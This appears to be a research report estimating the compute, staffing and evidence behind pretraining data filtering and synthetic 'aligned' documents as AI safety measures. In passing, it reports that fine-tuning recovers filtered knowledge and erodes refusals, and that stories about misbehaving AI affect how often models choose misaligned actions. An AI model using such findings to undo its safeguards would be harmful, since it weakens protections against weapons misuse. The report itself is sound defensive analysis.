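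SafeLM's ratings give an idea of how much data a stricter filter would remove. A filter that removed everything rated 3 or higher would take out 4.7% of documents. Lowering the threshold to 2 would raise that to 12.9%, and lowering it to 1 would raise it to 22.6%. Even then, the developer wouldn't know how many harmful documents it had kept without auditing those rated 0.

A classifier's ability to overcome mistakes in its labels also depends on whether it classifies tokens or whole documents. Rathi and Radford trained a very small classifier, used it to label new text, and then trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than the small one at classifying tokens, but was consistently less accurate at classifying whole documents. Token classifiers also worked well with crude labels. When Sonnet labelled whole sentences or documents and every token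 inherited the label, the resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data.

One possible reason is that a document provides only one document label but thousands of token labels, which give a classifier more chances to average out the errors. If the result also holds for dangerous biology, a developer that filters whole documents has more reason to pay for expert labels than one that masks tokens. O'Brien's classifier classifies whole documents, and nearly a third of its training labels came from Llama. Experts could start with the web documents that the classifier and Llama labelled differently. Reviewing 2,000 of these at the specialist's rate assumed above would cost about $33,000, slightly more than the GPU-hours for one of O'Brien's training runs.

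## Trial runs, removed data and lost capability

A developer cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy alone how its filter will change the finished model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives an example from quality filtering. Its method, BETR, ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A fastText classifier predicted the ranking with 75.4% accuracy, and a language model with 302 million parameters predicted it with 82.4%. Yet the model trained on the documents fastText selected scored slightly higher on benchmarks, at 62.2%, than the model trained on the language model's selection, at 61.6%.

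Safety interventions have produced bigger surprises. Rathi and Radford trained a model on text with whole medical documents removed, then taught it to refuse medical questions. It refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, a model trained on stories about misbehaving AI systems chose misaligned actions less often than one trained without them. Either result would have been hard to predict by inspecting the training data.

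A developer therefore has to train two models that differ only in the intervention and compare them. To test a filter, it has to train both from scratch, because a model that has already learned from a document can't stand in for one that never saw it. Added documents are easier to test, since both models can start from the same partly trained model.

The models also have to be large enough to learn the dangerous material, because a filter can't lower a score that is already at chance. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions and spent the rest of their compute on filtering experiments. Rathi and Radford found that even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical benchmarks when trained on ordinary web text, so they switched to educational web pages. Their smaller models were still too weak for those benchmarks,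 so they could only measure how well these models predicted medical text.

### One training run against one filtering pass

Each *Deep Ignorance* model took 15,632 GPU-hours to train, or about five days on 128 H100s, while the filtering pass took 2,880 GPU-hours. Training a pair of models to test the filter therefore takes almost eleven times as many GPU-hours as running it. Measured in FLOPs, a single training run took about 400 times as much computation as the scan and 120 times as much as the whole filter, including set-up. The ratio is lower in GPU-hours because the filtering job used its GPUs inefficiently.

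O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, about eighty times the price of the filtering pass at $2 per GPU-hour. The models they released appear to come from four pretraining runs on differently filtered text, which branched into eight midtraining runs. At the measured speed, these runs would take about 68,000 GPU-hours, or $136,000 at the same price, which is less than a third of the contract. Training all eight models separately from the start would have taken 125,000 GPU-hours, so branching saved almost half of that compute.

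The remaining $340,000 may have paid for unreleased runs, a higher hourly price or time lost to the hardware faults that the researchers mention in their acknowledgements. The contract may also have covered more computing than they used. It did not cover developing the filters, which they did on donated GPUs, or attacking the finished models, which they did on a separate cluster. The attacks needed little compute. Fine-tuning a model on text about biological threats took about 17 hours on two H200s, roughly 0.2% of the GPU-hours for a training run.

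Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100-hours for each run, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. They saved most of one run by using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline. However, they reshuffled the data for the models given synthetic documents throughout training, so those models also differed from the baseline in the order of their text.

The cost also prevented Tice's group from repeating runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models, so comparing one run with the intervention to one without it can't separate this variation from the intervention's effect. The group tested each model with eight versions of the prompt and at several points during midtraining. These tests show how much a model's score depends on the prompt's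 wording and the time of testing, but not how much a second training run would have changed it.

A standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how many repeats a developer needs. Let d be the drop in a benchmark score that it wants to detect, and σ the standard deviation of the score between runs that differ only in their seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

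16 × (σ / d)²

runs of each version. The table assumes that σ is one percentage point and that each run costs $40,000.

| Drop to detect | Runs of each version | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1 | $80,000 |
| 2 points | 4 | $320,000 |
| 1 point | 16 | $1.3 million |
| 0.5 points | 64 | $5.1 million |

The true value of σ could be higher or lower, but small side effects take many runs to rule out because, under the formula, halving the drop that a developer wants to detect quadruples the number of runs needed.

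Training runs are much cheaper to repeat with smaller models. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 521 million parameters on two H200s, and models of 1 billion and 1.8 billion on eight. They gave each model roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest needed about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At 40% utilisation that is about 270 GPU-hours, or $550. A 521-million-parameter model would cost less than $50. They could therefore train a series of these models with filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, which would have been very expensive at 6.9 billion parameters.

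The next table shows what trials would cost a developer planning the $12.6 million run from the earlier example, which trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

| Trial | Compute, relative to the final run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two models like Rathi and Radford's largest | 0.01% | $1,100 |
| Two models like those of O'Brien and colleagues | 0.5% | $63,000 |
| Two models with a tenth of the final run's compute each | 20% | $2.5 million |
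| A second full-size model without the intervention | 100% | $12.6 million |

A keyword-and-classifier filter for the same run would cost about $5,000 if well engineered and about $160,000 if it wasted as much GPU time as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Small trials cost about as much as the filter, while a pair at a tenth of full scale costs at least fifteen times as much. A developer that already trains mid-sized models to test its data could reuse one of them as the baseline and pay only for the other model in each pair.

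### What small models can show about large ones

A developer can rely on small trial runs only as far as the effect of filtering changes predictably with scale. The best public evidence on this comes from Rathi and Radford, who estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. They called the ratio of the filtered model's compute to this estimate the slowdown. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 when they removed individual medical tokens and about 30 when they removed whole documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

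The 7,000 figure is less precise than it looks. With a constant ratio of text to parameters, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the figure must come from extending the unfiltered models' trend below the smallest model the paper describes. The result still implies that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with 61 million parameters, which is a very large effect.

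They also used the same labelling method to prepare the filter and the test, removing tokens from the medical test text that their sparse autoencoder didn't label as medical. If that method consistently missed some kind of medical knowledge, the filter would probably leave it in the training data and the test would not measure it. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which avoid this problem. Their scores in subjects unrelated to medicine did not drop noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. Removing tokens still worked better than removing documents on some of the medical tests, but the difference was much smaller than 7,000 against 30.

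A growing slowdown doesn't mean that the filtered model stops learning. Suppose that the error on medical text falls in proportion to C^(−α) for unfiltered models trained with compute C, and to C^(−β) for filtered ones, where β is smaller than α. A filtered model then matches an unfiltered model trained with compute proportional to

C^(β/α).

This grows more slowly than C, so the slowdown increases with scale. But this quantity still grows, so larger filtered models know more medicine than smaller ones. For safety, how much a model knows matters more than the slowdown, because a model is dangerous once it knows enough to help someone build a weapon.

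If the measured slowdowns held for a frontier model, the capability lost would depend heavily on the filtering method. With a 30-fold slowdown from document filtering, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about the size of Grok 4's, would match an unfiltered run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's training compute, so the filtered model might have roughly the medical knowledge of a good commercial model from 2024. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it would match a run of 7 × 10²² FLOPs, about three times the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model. The real slowdowns could be larger, since they grew with scale in the experiments, but this extrapolation is uncertain because the frontier run is about a million times larger than the largest one tested.

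Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. There is a great deal of text about medicine, so a filter that misses a few documents in a hundred still removes most of what a model could learn from. Text about weapons is rare, and a handful of missed papers might contain the important steps. Making a weapon also takes planning, troubleshooting and general laboratory skill, which a narrow filter is designed to leave in the corpus. It is hard to say in which direction these differences would change the result.

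Small trials can also differ from frontier runs in how much training text they use per parameter. Rathi and Radford's models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) takes 600 as typical of a recent large model, based on DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a model is trained on far more text for its size, including more of whatever the filter missed. Small models are also too weak at web search and long tasks to show whether they could find the missing knowledge for themselves.

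The evidence on attacks is more encouraging for filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered and RMU-treated models on medical text until these predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. RMU is a method for removing knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, and a model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much. Larger models of every kind needed less text relative to their pretraining to recover, but the amount fell fastest for those treated with RMU. Filtering may therefore become easier to undo at larger scales while its advantage over RMU grows.

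### Replacing what the filter removes

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to flag text about AI, which made up 9.30% of their pretraining data and 7.88% of their midtraining data. Both groups refilled the corpus so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Tice's group resampled the remaining text, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens in a 500-billion-token pretraining set.

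Refilling the corpus this way doesn't change the amount of training compute, but the model sees some text twice instead of new text. The repetition matters little at such low rates. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of repeating data began to diminish only after about four passes.

A filter can remove a larger share of the text than of the documents. By the earlier estimates, the documents that the strong filter removed held about 17% of the tokens, and about eight in nine of them were harmless.

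Replacing 9.3% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer with a larger pool of web text would only need to scan more of it. If it had to generate the replacement text with a 32-billion-parameter model, generation alone would cost about $500,000 at the rate estimated earlier, or 4% of the $12.6 million training run. That is more than even a badly engineered filter would cost.

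Filtering could remove more capability from larger models if they make better use of text that smaller ones don't need. Mohri and colleagues tested this with quality filters. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions, often with many passes over the same text. On the smallest sample, five standard filters kept between 2% and 50% of the text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than any of the filtered versions. For the smallest model, it seemed unlikely ever to beat four of them.

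Even scrambled text did surprisingly little harm when added to training data. Mohri and colleagues added web documents whose words they had put in random order, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled documents. They suggest that scrambled text still shows which words belong together, such as "Paris" and "France."

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to reach that point, but ten passes over the 10-billion-token one. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the 13% kept by the RefinedWeb filter at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. They cite a forecast that the largest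 training runs of 2030 will use 10²⁹ FLOPs.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points in the same direction but suggests a much earlier date. With BETR, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 30% at 10²³. The fitted rule is

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where C is the training compute in FLOPs. Taken literally, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute. The paper warns that a different curve may fit better near 100%, and the best percentage rose much more slowly when a model of fixed size trained on more and more text. BETR also started from web text that had already been through light filtering, so keeping all of it is a less extreme choice than keeping all of Common Crawl. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 25,000, which makes both poor guides to timing.

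Neither experiment tested a safety filter, which removes a different kind of text. A quality filter discards spam, fragments and repetition. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a corpus that had already passed a quality filter that keeps about 1% of the raw web, and their keyword list picked out mainly scientific writing. The text their filter discarded is therefore probably already valuable for small models, and its value may not rise as steeply with compute as that of low-quality pages. The results also suggest that this text becomes easier to replace as models grow, since a larger model can learn more from the ordinary web pages that take its place.

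General text can't make up for lost specialised knowledge, though. Compared with no filtering, BETR needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but more than half on Winogrande, which tests whether a model understands what a pronoun refers to. This is probably because knowledge of a particular subject is concentrated in fewer documents than general language skill. If so, removing 9% of a corpus could leave average scores unchanged but seriously weaken a model's knowledge of one branch of biology.

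### Measured losses in other abilities

In the published experiments, filtering has done little visible damage to general ability. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found no significant loss on harmless benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues averaged scores on four general benchmarks and got 56.1% for the unfiltered model and between 55.5% and 57.9% for their four main filtered models. The model trained with the strong filter, which removed the most text, had the lowest score.

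The individual scores show how noisy these comparisons are. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, one filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 7 points. Removing documents about viruses is unlikely to have caused this improvement. If chance or a small change in the replacement text can raise a score by that much, it can also hide a loss of a point or two.

Adding synthetic documents had a clearer cost. Tice and colleagues tested their models on seven benchmarks after post-training.

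| Change to the training text | Average of seven | ARC-Easy | PIQA (physical common sense) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 85% | 66% | 53% |
| Text about AI removed | 48% | 83% | 65% | 53% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 45% | 74% | 55% | 51% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 47% | 83% | 58% | 47% |
| Aligned documents in the final billion tokens | 47% | 83% | 63% | 47% |

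Tice and colleagues describe an average drop of 2 to 4 points as minimal, but scores on some benchmarks fell further, including by 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA when the documents appeared throughout training. They also say MMLU scores stayed largely consistent, but adding the documents late lowered them by 6 points.

Adding stories about AI, equal to about 1% of the text, seems unlikely to make a model that much worse at school science. Tice and colleagues offer other explanations. Earlier researchers had tuned the web corpus to do well on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The change in data order or chance could also have contributed. They couldn't separate these causes without more runs, so their figures are better evidence that the loss is moderate than of its exact size.

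A loss of capability too small to detect could still cost more than the filter. If removing text made a model only as good as one trained with 1% less compute, the loss would be worth $126,000 on a $12.6 million training run and about $4 million on the run for GPT-4.5. No published trial is nearly precise enough to measure a difference that small.

### Whether filtering suits chemical and biological weapons

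Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering's main advantage is that nobody can extract knowledge a model lacks, whether by tricking the model or stealing its parameters. But removing only text directly about these weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do, and broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the model much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers, because it can update them when new attacks appear. Wei said the balance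 might differ for other threats, such as models learning from papers about how to control AI systems.

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, writing in a personal capacity, replied that this was useful but too little evidence to settle the matter. Wei hadn't said how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, how much harmless knowledge they removed, what replaced the removed text, or whether the company had trained models for this purpose or extrapolated from simpler experiments. In the co-author's experience, the choice of replacement text mattered a great deal, and adding more general biology in place of the flagged documents prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* filter had brought scores on dangerous biology close to chance without noticeably lowering scores on college-level biology.

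The co-author also proposed a way to avoid the conflict with science. A developer could train a base model on filtered text for most users, then continue pretraining a copy on the removed text for registered biologists. If the removed text made up 8.4% of the corpus, training on all of it would add about $1 million to the $12.6 million run, plus the cost of a second round of post-training. Training only on the relevant part would cost much less.

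The published scores only partly support the co-author. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the filtered models scored 24% to 27% when they judged each answer separately, about the same as guessing. When the filtered models saw all four options together, they scored 34% to 37% on questions chosen to be hard to guess, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model. The researchers suspect that the filtered models used clues in the options, but the models may also have kept some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

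Wei's point about tools is stronger, because the same researchers found that filtered models could use dangerous information when it was given to them. The point applies less to open-weight models, because their developers can't check what people ask and anyone can fine-tune away the refusals. Filtering may therefore be worth its cost for open-weight models even if Anthropic was right about its own models.

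The disagreement about science is harder for outsiders to resolve. Anthropic hasn't published the experiments Wei described, and the *Deep Ignorance* models are too small to do the scientific work he wanted to protect. The co-author said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research (the group that ran Tice and colleagues' experiments) both wanted to measure how filtering changes with scale but didn't have enough compute. The co-author hoped they could begin in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half.

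## How many people the work takes

Few groups outside the large laboratories have changed pretraining data to make a model safer. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune magazine that such work is too expensive and time-consuming for most universities and non-profits (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). She said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources but keep their pretraining methods secret because of competition and worries about copyright. Most of the evidence on staffing therefore comes from a few public projects and from job advertisements.

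### The jobs involved

Someone has to define what data to remove or add. O'Brien and colleagues largely avoided this work by using the WMDP benchmark as their definition of dangerous biology. They note that a real product needs a precise boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that attempts to draw one usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. Drawing this boundary requires someone who understands both the dangerous subject and how models learn, and few people do. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two sets of written rules on weapons, with different focuses.

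Deciding what to add can take several attempts. In addition to documents targeting specific high-stakes situations, Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of fiction, one of them a set of 5,219 public-domain stories with a benevolent AI written in. Models trained on either kind of fiction chose misaligned actions much more often than models trained on the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues suspect that too much of the fiction was plot and scenery.

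Building the pipeline means writing the code that finds, scores and changes documents. A team that already curates pretraining data will have much of this code. Anthropic, for instance, has advertised for engineers to join a Data Ingestion team that runs a large web crawler and experiments with ways to improve data quality. Safety work still adds other tasks. Rathi and Radford labelled text that was split into tokens the way Google's Gemma model splits it, then had to relabel it because their own models split it differently. They also tried five other ready-made encoders, all of which did worse than ModernBERT.

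Evaluations can take a lot of work even when a benchmark already exists. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the answer options from WMDP's biology questions, and the models still picked the right answer 50–55% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then excluded the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly, leaving 868. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on the excluded questions and 43% on the rest, so the full benchmark would have overstated its knowledge.

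The researchers also had to rule out the possibility that the filtered models scored low because filtering had removed the multiple-choice exercises that teach a model the format. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both improved by only about two points on the questions about dangerous biology. A data team may not have anyone who would think to check this.

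Trial runs need people who can keep a training job running on a hundred or more GPUs. Delays are expensive because a reserved cluster of 128 H100s costs about $43,000 a week at $2 per GPU-hour, even when it sits idle. Frontier developers already employ such people. Smaller groups may have to rely on outside help, as O'Brien and colleagues did when their rented hardware failed.

The result then has to fit into the data mix, the proportions of each kind of text the model is trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues applied their classifier to midtraining data, they replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. At a large company, such a swap will involve other staff. The duties in Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Tokens (Pre-training)* include optimising the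 data mix, so anyone adding safety documents there would have to work with that team. Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to implement and does little harm to the model's other abilities.

Finally, somebody has to keep the system current. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material on the data for its 2025 open-weight model, according to a company document that Goldman quotes. GPT-4o had come out more than a year earlier, so one set of filters can apparently serve several models, though it's unclear how much rechecking OpenAI did.

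### From author counts to person-months

Rathi and Radford's paper has two authors, the paper by Tice and colleagues has six, *Deep Ignorance* has ten and the Anthropic study has eleven. Author counts are a poor guide to the amount of work. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien led the pretraining and filtering and fixed the problems with the benchmark. Stephen Casper led the attacks on the models and the comparisons with other safeguards. Five other authors provided technical, logistical and writing support, and three were advisers. If the leads worked full time, the five supporters one day a week and the advisers one day a month, the ten authors did the work of slightly more than three full-time people.

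Author lists also leave people out. O'Brien and colleagues thank one person for coordinating the two organisations and another for help with computing. Tice and colleagues thank more than forty people for discussions, feedback and support. Chen and colleagues trained their models at Anthropic, where other staff presumably maintained the training code and the corpus.

Experience also affects how long the work takes. Alec Radford was the first author of the 2019 paper on GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and two newcomers might have needed far longer to do the same project. Kyle O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and Tice and colleagues' study, so the second team already had some relevant experience.

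None of the four groups appears to have published its person-months, but the release dates of the tools they used limit how long some of the work could have taken. *Deep Ignorance* used ModernBERT, released in December 2024, for its final classifier and came out in August 2025, so the classifier and every training run that depended on it took about eight months at most. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, to write the questions behind their synthetic documents. Their preprint is dated 23 February 2026, so they generated the documents, trained models on them and tested the results in three months at most.

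Rathi and Radford thank their office neighbours for letting them take over a whiteboard "over the course of the summer". Their preprint appeared the following February. The table is based on the assumption that both worked on the project full time for three to eight months.

| Project | Authors | Assumed full-time staff | Months | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 2 | 2 | 3 to 8 | 6 to 16 |
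| Tice and colleagues, after Opus 4.5 | 6 | up to 6 | up to 3 | up to 18 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, after ModernBERT | 10 | about 3 | up to 8 | up to 25 |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The figures for Tice's and O'Brien's groups exclude any work the groups did before those tools existed, such as planning and failed early attempts. Even so, the table suggests that an experienced team can produce a research result in one or two person-years, perhaps somewhat more.

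Waiting for models to train can't account for most of this time. The released *Deep Ignorance* models needed an estimated 68,000 GPU-hours, or about 22 days on the group's 128 GPUs.

### What these teams did not have to build

The totals would have been much higher without open tools and data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models with GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's open training library, and copied the architecture of an earlier EleutherAI model. Their web corpus was public, and the company Zyphra had already removed duplicates from it.

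Tice and colleagues say their paper would not exist without open code and data from EleutherAI, Zyphra, AI2 and Hugging Face. With these, they did not have to write a system for training across many GPUs or collect a corpus. For post-training, they used a public set of 2.15 million conversations from AI2's OLMo 3 project. An outside partner, Hyperstition, curated hundreds of thousands of stories for some experiments, and AiSafety.info helped them obtain a labelled collection of writing on AI safety. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing and other supporters provided the compute.

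Rathi and Radford used a public corpus and Google's published sparse autoencoders. They also thank a colleague for help with computing, and say the project would have taken about ten times as long without it. The author count doesn't include him.

A developer that already trains large models has its own data pipeline, and a university group working on English text can borrow one. A new company or a national project working in a language with few open corpora may have to build one before it can filter anything.

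### Salaries and the cost of a team

At least one frontier developer employs people specifically for this work. OpenAI's October 2025 job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* offered a base salary of $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity. OpenAI says the team aims to build safety evaluations that work earlier in training and to give models safer tendencies through changes to pretraining and midtraining, so its work is broader than data filtering. OpenAI does not appear to have published the team's size.

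OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* (2026), a posting for a job in the same department, lists a slightly lower pay range of $295,000 to $445,000. OpenAI has also advertised the pretraining safety job at that range.

People who work on pretraining data can cost even more. Jobera, a site that collects job advertisements, listed a post on Anthropic's Tokens team at $350,000 to $500,000 in May 2026. Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, an advertisement for a job scaling up pretraining, gives a range of $350,000 to $850,000. By comparison, Anthropic has offered $315,000 to $340,000 for a job that calls for some familiarity with technical AI safety research. Borrowing an engineer from the data team may save a developer from having to hire, but the engineer's time is still expensive.

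The next table uses $370,000, the middle of OpenAI's lower range. It adds 30% for payroll taxes, benefits, equipment and office space. The 30% is an assumption, because the developers don't publish their overheads. Equity is harder to estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gave ranges for research staff's share of development cost with and without equity. If the ends of those ranges refer to the same models, equity raises the cost of staff by roughly 75% to 95%. The last column adds 85% for equity, the middle of that range.

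| Team | Base salaries | With overhead | With overhead and equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | $0.7 million | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |
| 5 people | $1.9 million | $2.4 million | $4.4 million |
| 10 people | $3.7 million | $4.8 million | $8.9 million |

Even without equity, employing five people for a year costs about 19% as much as a $12.6 million training run. That is fifteen times the earlier estimate for a badly engineered filtering pass for that run. The team could work on several models in that year, which would lower the staff cost per model.

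Research groups outside the frontier laboratories pay their staff much less. At the laboratory rate with overhead, the 25 person-months estimated for *Deep Ignorance* would have cost about $1 million, twice the project's $476,000 compute contract. At an assumed full cost of $100,000 per person per year, the same work would have cost about $210,000, less than half the contract. Fellowships supported Neil Rathi and partly supported O'Brien, so the lower rate is probably closer to what these projects spent. At that rate, compute is the larger expense for a public research group, though staff may well be the larger expense for a frontier laboratory.

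The same salaries provide a rough estimate of what open infrastructure is worth. A group that had to hire three pretraining engineers for a year to write its own training code would spend about $2.3 million, nearly five times the *Deep Ignorance* compute contract. This assumes the middle of Anthropic's salary range for that job and the same overhead.

### From a research result to a production system

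The public projects ended with a paper and a set of models. A production system has to cover every language and source of text the developer uses, usually for several kinds of danger, and be ready when each training run starts. A fault could delay a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone also needs the authority to settle disputes when a filter lowers a score that another team cares about.

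There is almost no public evidence on how many people the work takes. Chen and colleagues do not say whether Anthropic used their filter in a released model. Biderman told Goldman that the laboratories "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

The staffing figures below, in full-time people, are therefore guesses. The research column starts from the estimate of three people for *Deep Ignorance*. The production column is for a hypothetical developer that filters a few topics and maintains one set of synthetic documents.

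| Job | Research result | Production system | Could an existing team share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining what to remove or add | 0.25 | 1 | Very little |
| Building the pipeline | 0.75 | 1 | Mostly |
| Writing evaluations | 1 | 1 | Partly |
| Running trials | 1 | 1 | Mostly |
| Fitting the result into the data mix | 0 | 0.5 | Mostly |
| Keeping it current | 0 | 0.5 | Partly |
| Total | 3 | 5 | |

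The three jobs that an existing team could mostly share make up half of the production total, so the developer might hire only two or three new people. The shared half would still cost about $1.4 million a year at the middle of the range Jobera listed for the Tokens team, with the same overhead. That cost would appear in the data team's budget, where anyone adding up spending on safety could easily miss it.

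Two people could perhaps maintain a filter that already works. A developer adding many topics at once might want ten, because each new topic needs its own definition, labels and evaluations, even if all the topics use the same pipeline.

### Whether coding agents reduce the number

Language models already do some work that staff would otherwise do. Tice and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write all 4,174 of their test questions. At half an hour per question, a person would have needed more than 2,000 hours, or about a working year. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 WMDP questions that make no sense unless the model can see all the answer options.

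Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, could do some of the engineering too. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much time they save on a pretraining data project, so any figure rests on assumptions. If agents halved the hours spent on the pipeline, the trials and the data mix, the production team above would shrink from 5 people to 3.75, saving about $600,000 a year before equity. Defining the danger and deciding whether to trust an evaluation would take as long as before.

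Rathi and Radford's experience could support either view of how much agents would help. An agent might now do part of their colleague's work if it was mainly engineering, but faster coding would not have shortened the wait for GPUs if the colleague's main contribution was getting them access. If engineering were cheaper, a team might also try more filters. Each serious candidate needs its own training run, so part of the saving on salaries might go on compute.

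## Which interventions need control of pretraining

Most groups that work on AI safety never get to choose a large model's pretraining data. They may have a published checkpoint (a copy of a model's parameters saved at some point in training), a finished open-weight model, or access to a model only through its developer's servers. Their options depend mainly on whether they want to add something to the model or remove something from it. They can add knowledge and examples of good behaviour at almost any stage. Removing knowledge the model has already learned is much harder, and the methods that seem to do it are easier to reverse.

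### What each kind of access allows

The table gives the computing cost of one more attempt, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The 6.9-billion-parameter figures are based on the training speed Tice and colleagues reported. The last column is based on the $12.6 million run from earlier sections.

| Access | What it allows | One more attempt, 6.9 billion parameters | One more attempt, 100 billion active parameters |
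|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | Filtering, loss masking, tagging, gradient routing, adding documents from the start | $40,000 | $12.6 million |
| A checkpoint from before midtraining | Choosing the midtraining data | $3,600 | $1.1 million |
| A base model from after midtraining | Continued pretraining on a billion tokens | $70 | $840 |
| The weights of a finished assistant | Unlearning, circuit breaking, fine-tuning | about $1 | about $10 |
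| A fine-tuning service | Training on the customer's own examples | the provider's price | the provider's price |
| No model | Supplying corpora, classifiers, documents and tests | the cost of the data | the cost of the data |

Midtraining uses one-eleventh of the tokens here, as it did for Tice's group. The figures for a finished assistant are based on unlearning with about 8 million tokens, the amount Rathi and Radford appear to have used.

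The first three rows leave out post-training, which the developer has to repeat after every change to the base model. In Tice and colleagues' post-training, the fine-tuning stage covered about 4 billion tokens, so it would have cost about $290, four times as much as the continued pretraining. The gap could be far wider at a frontier laboratory, because Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, turning an $840 attempt into a finished assistant could cost another $12.6 million. A developer would presumably test most attempts with a shorter version of post-training, although that might give a misleading result.

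Open-weight developers often publish the base model as well as the finished assistant, which lets outsiders do continued pretraining. If outsiders have only the assistant, training it further on documents can damage its existing safety training. When Minder and colleagues trained their assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the rate back to about 2%. Outsiders may not have the original examples and would then have to write substitutes.

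A fine-tuning service is more restrictive because the customer sends examples and the provider does the training. The customer therefore can't use any method that acts on the model's internal activity. A customer could send stories about well-behaved AI systems if the service accepted plain documents, but neither Tice's group nor Minder's tested this. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $5,000, or about 70 times the cost of renting GPUs to train the smaller model in the table.

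### Why removing knowledge has to start early

Every document a model trains on changes parameters throughout the network, and later documents change them again, so a developer can't simply subtract one document's effect. The dependable way to get a model that never learned from a document is to train it without that document.

Starting a filter partway through training loses much of its benefit. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and began masking medical text at different points. Starting 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective, measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. They didn't test whether starting late also made the medical knowledge easier to recover by fine-tuning.

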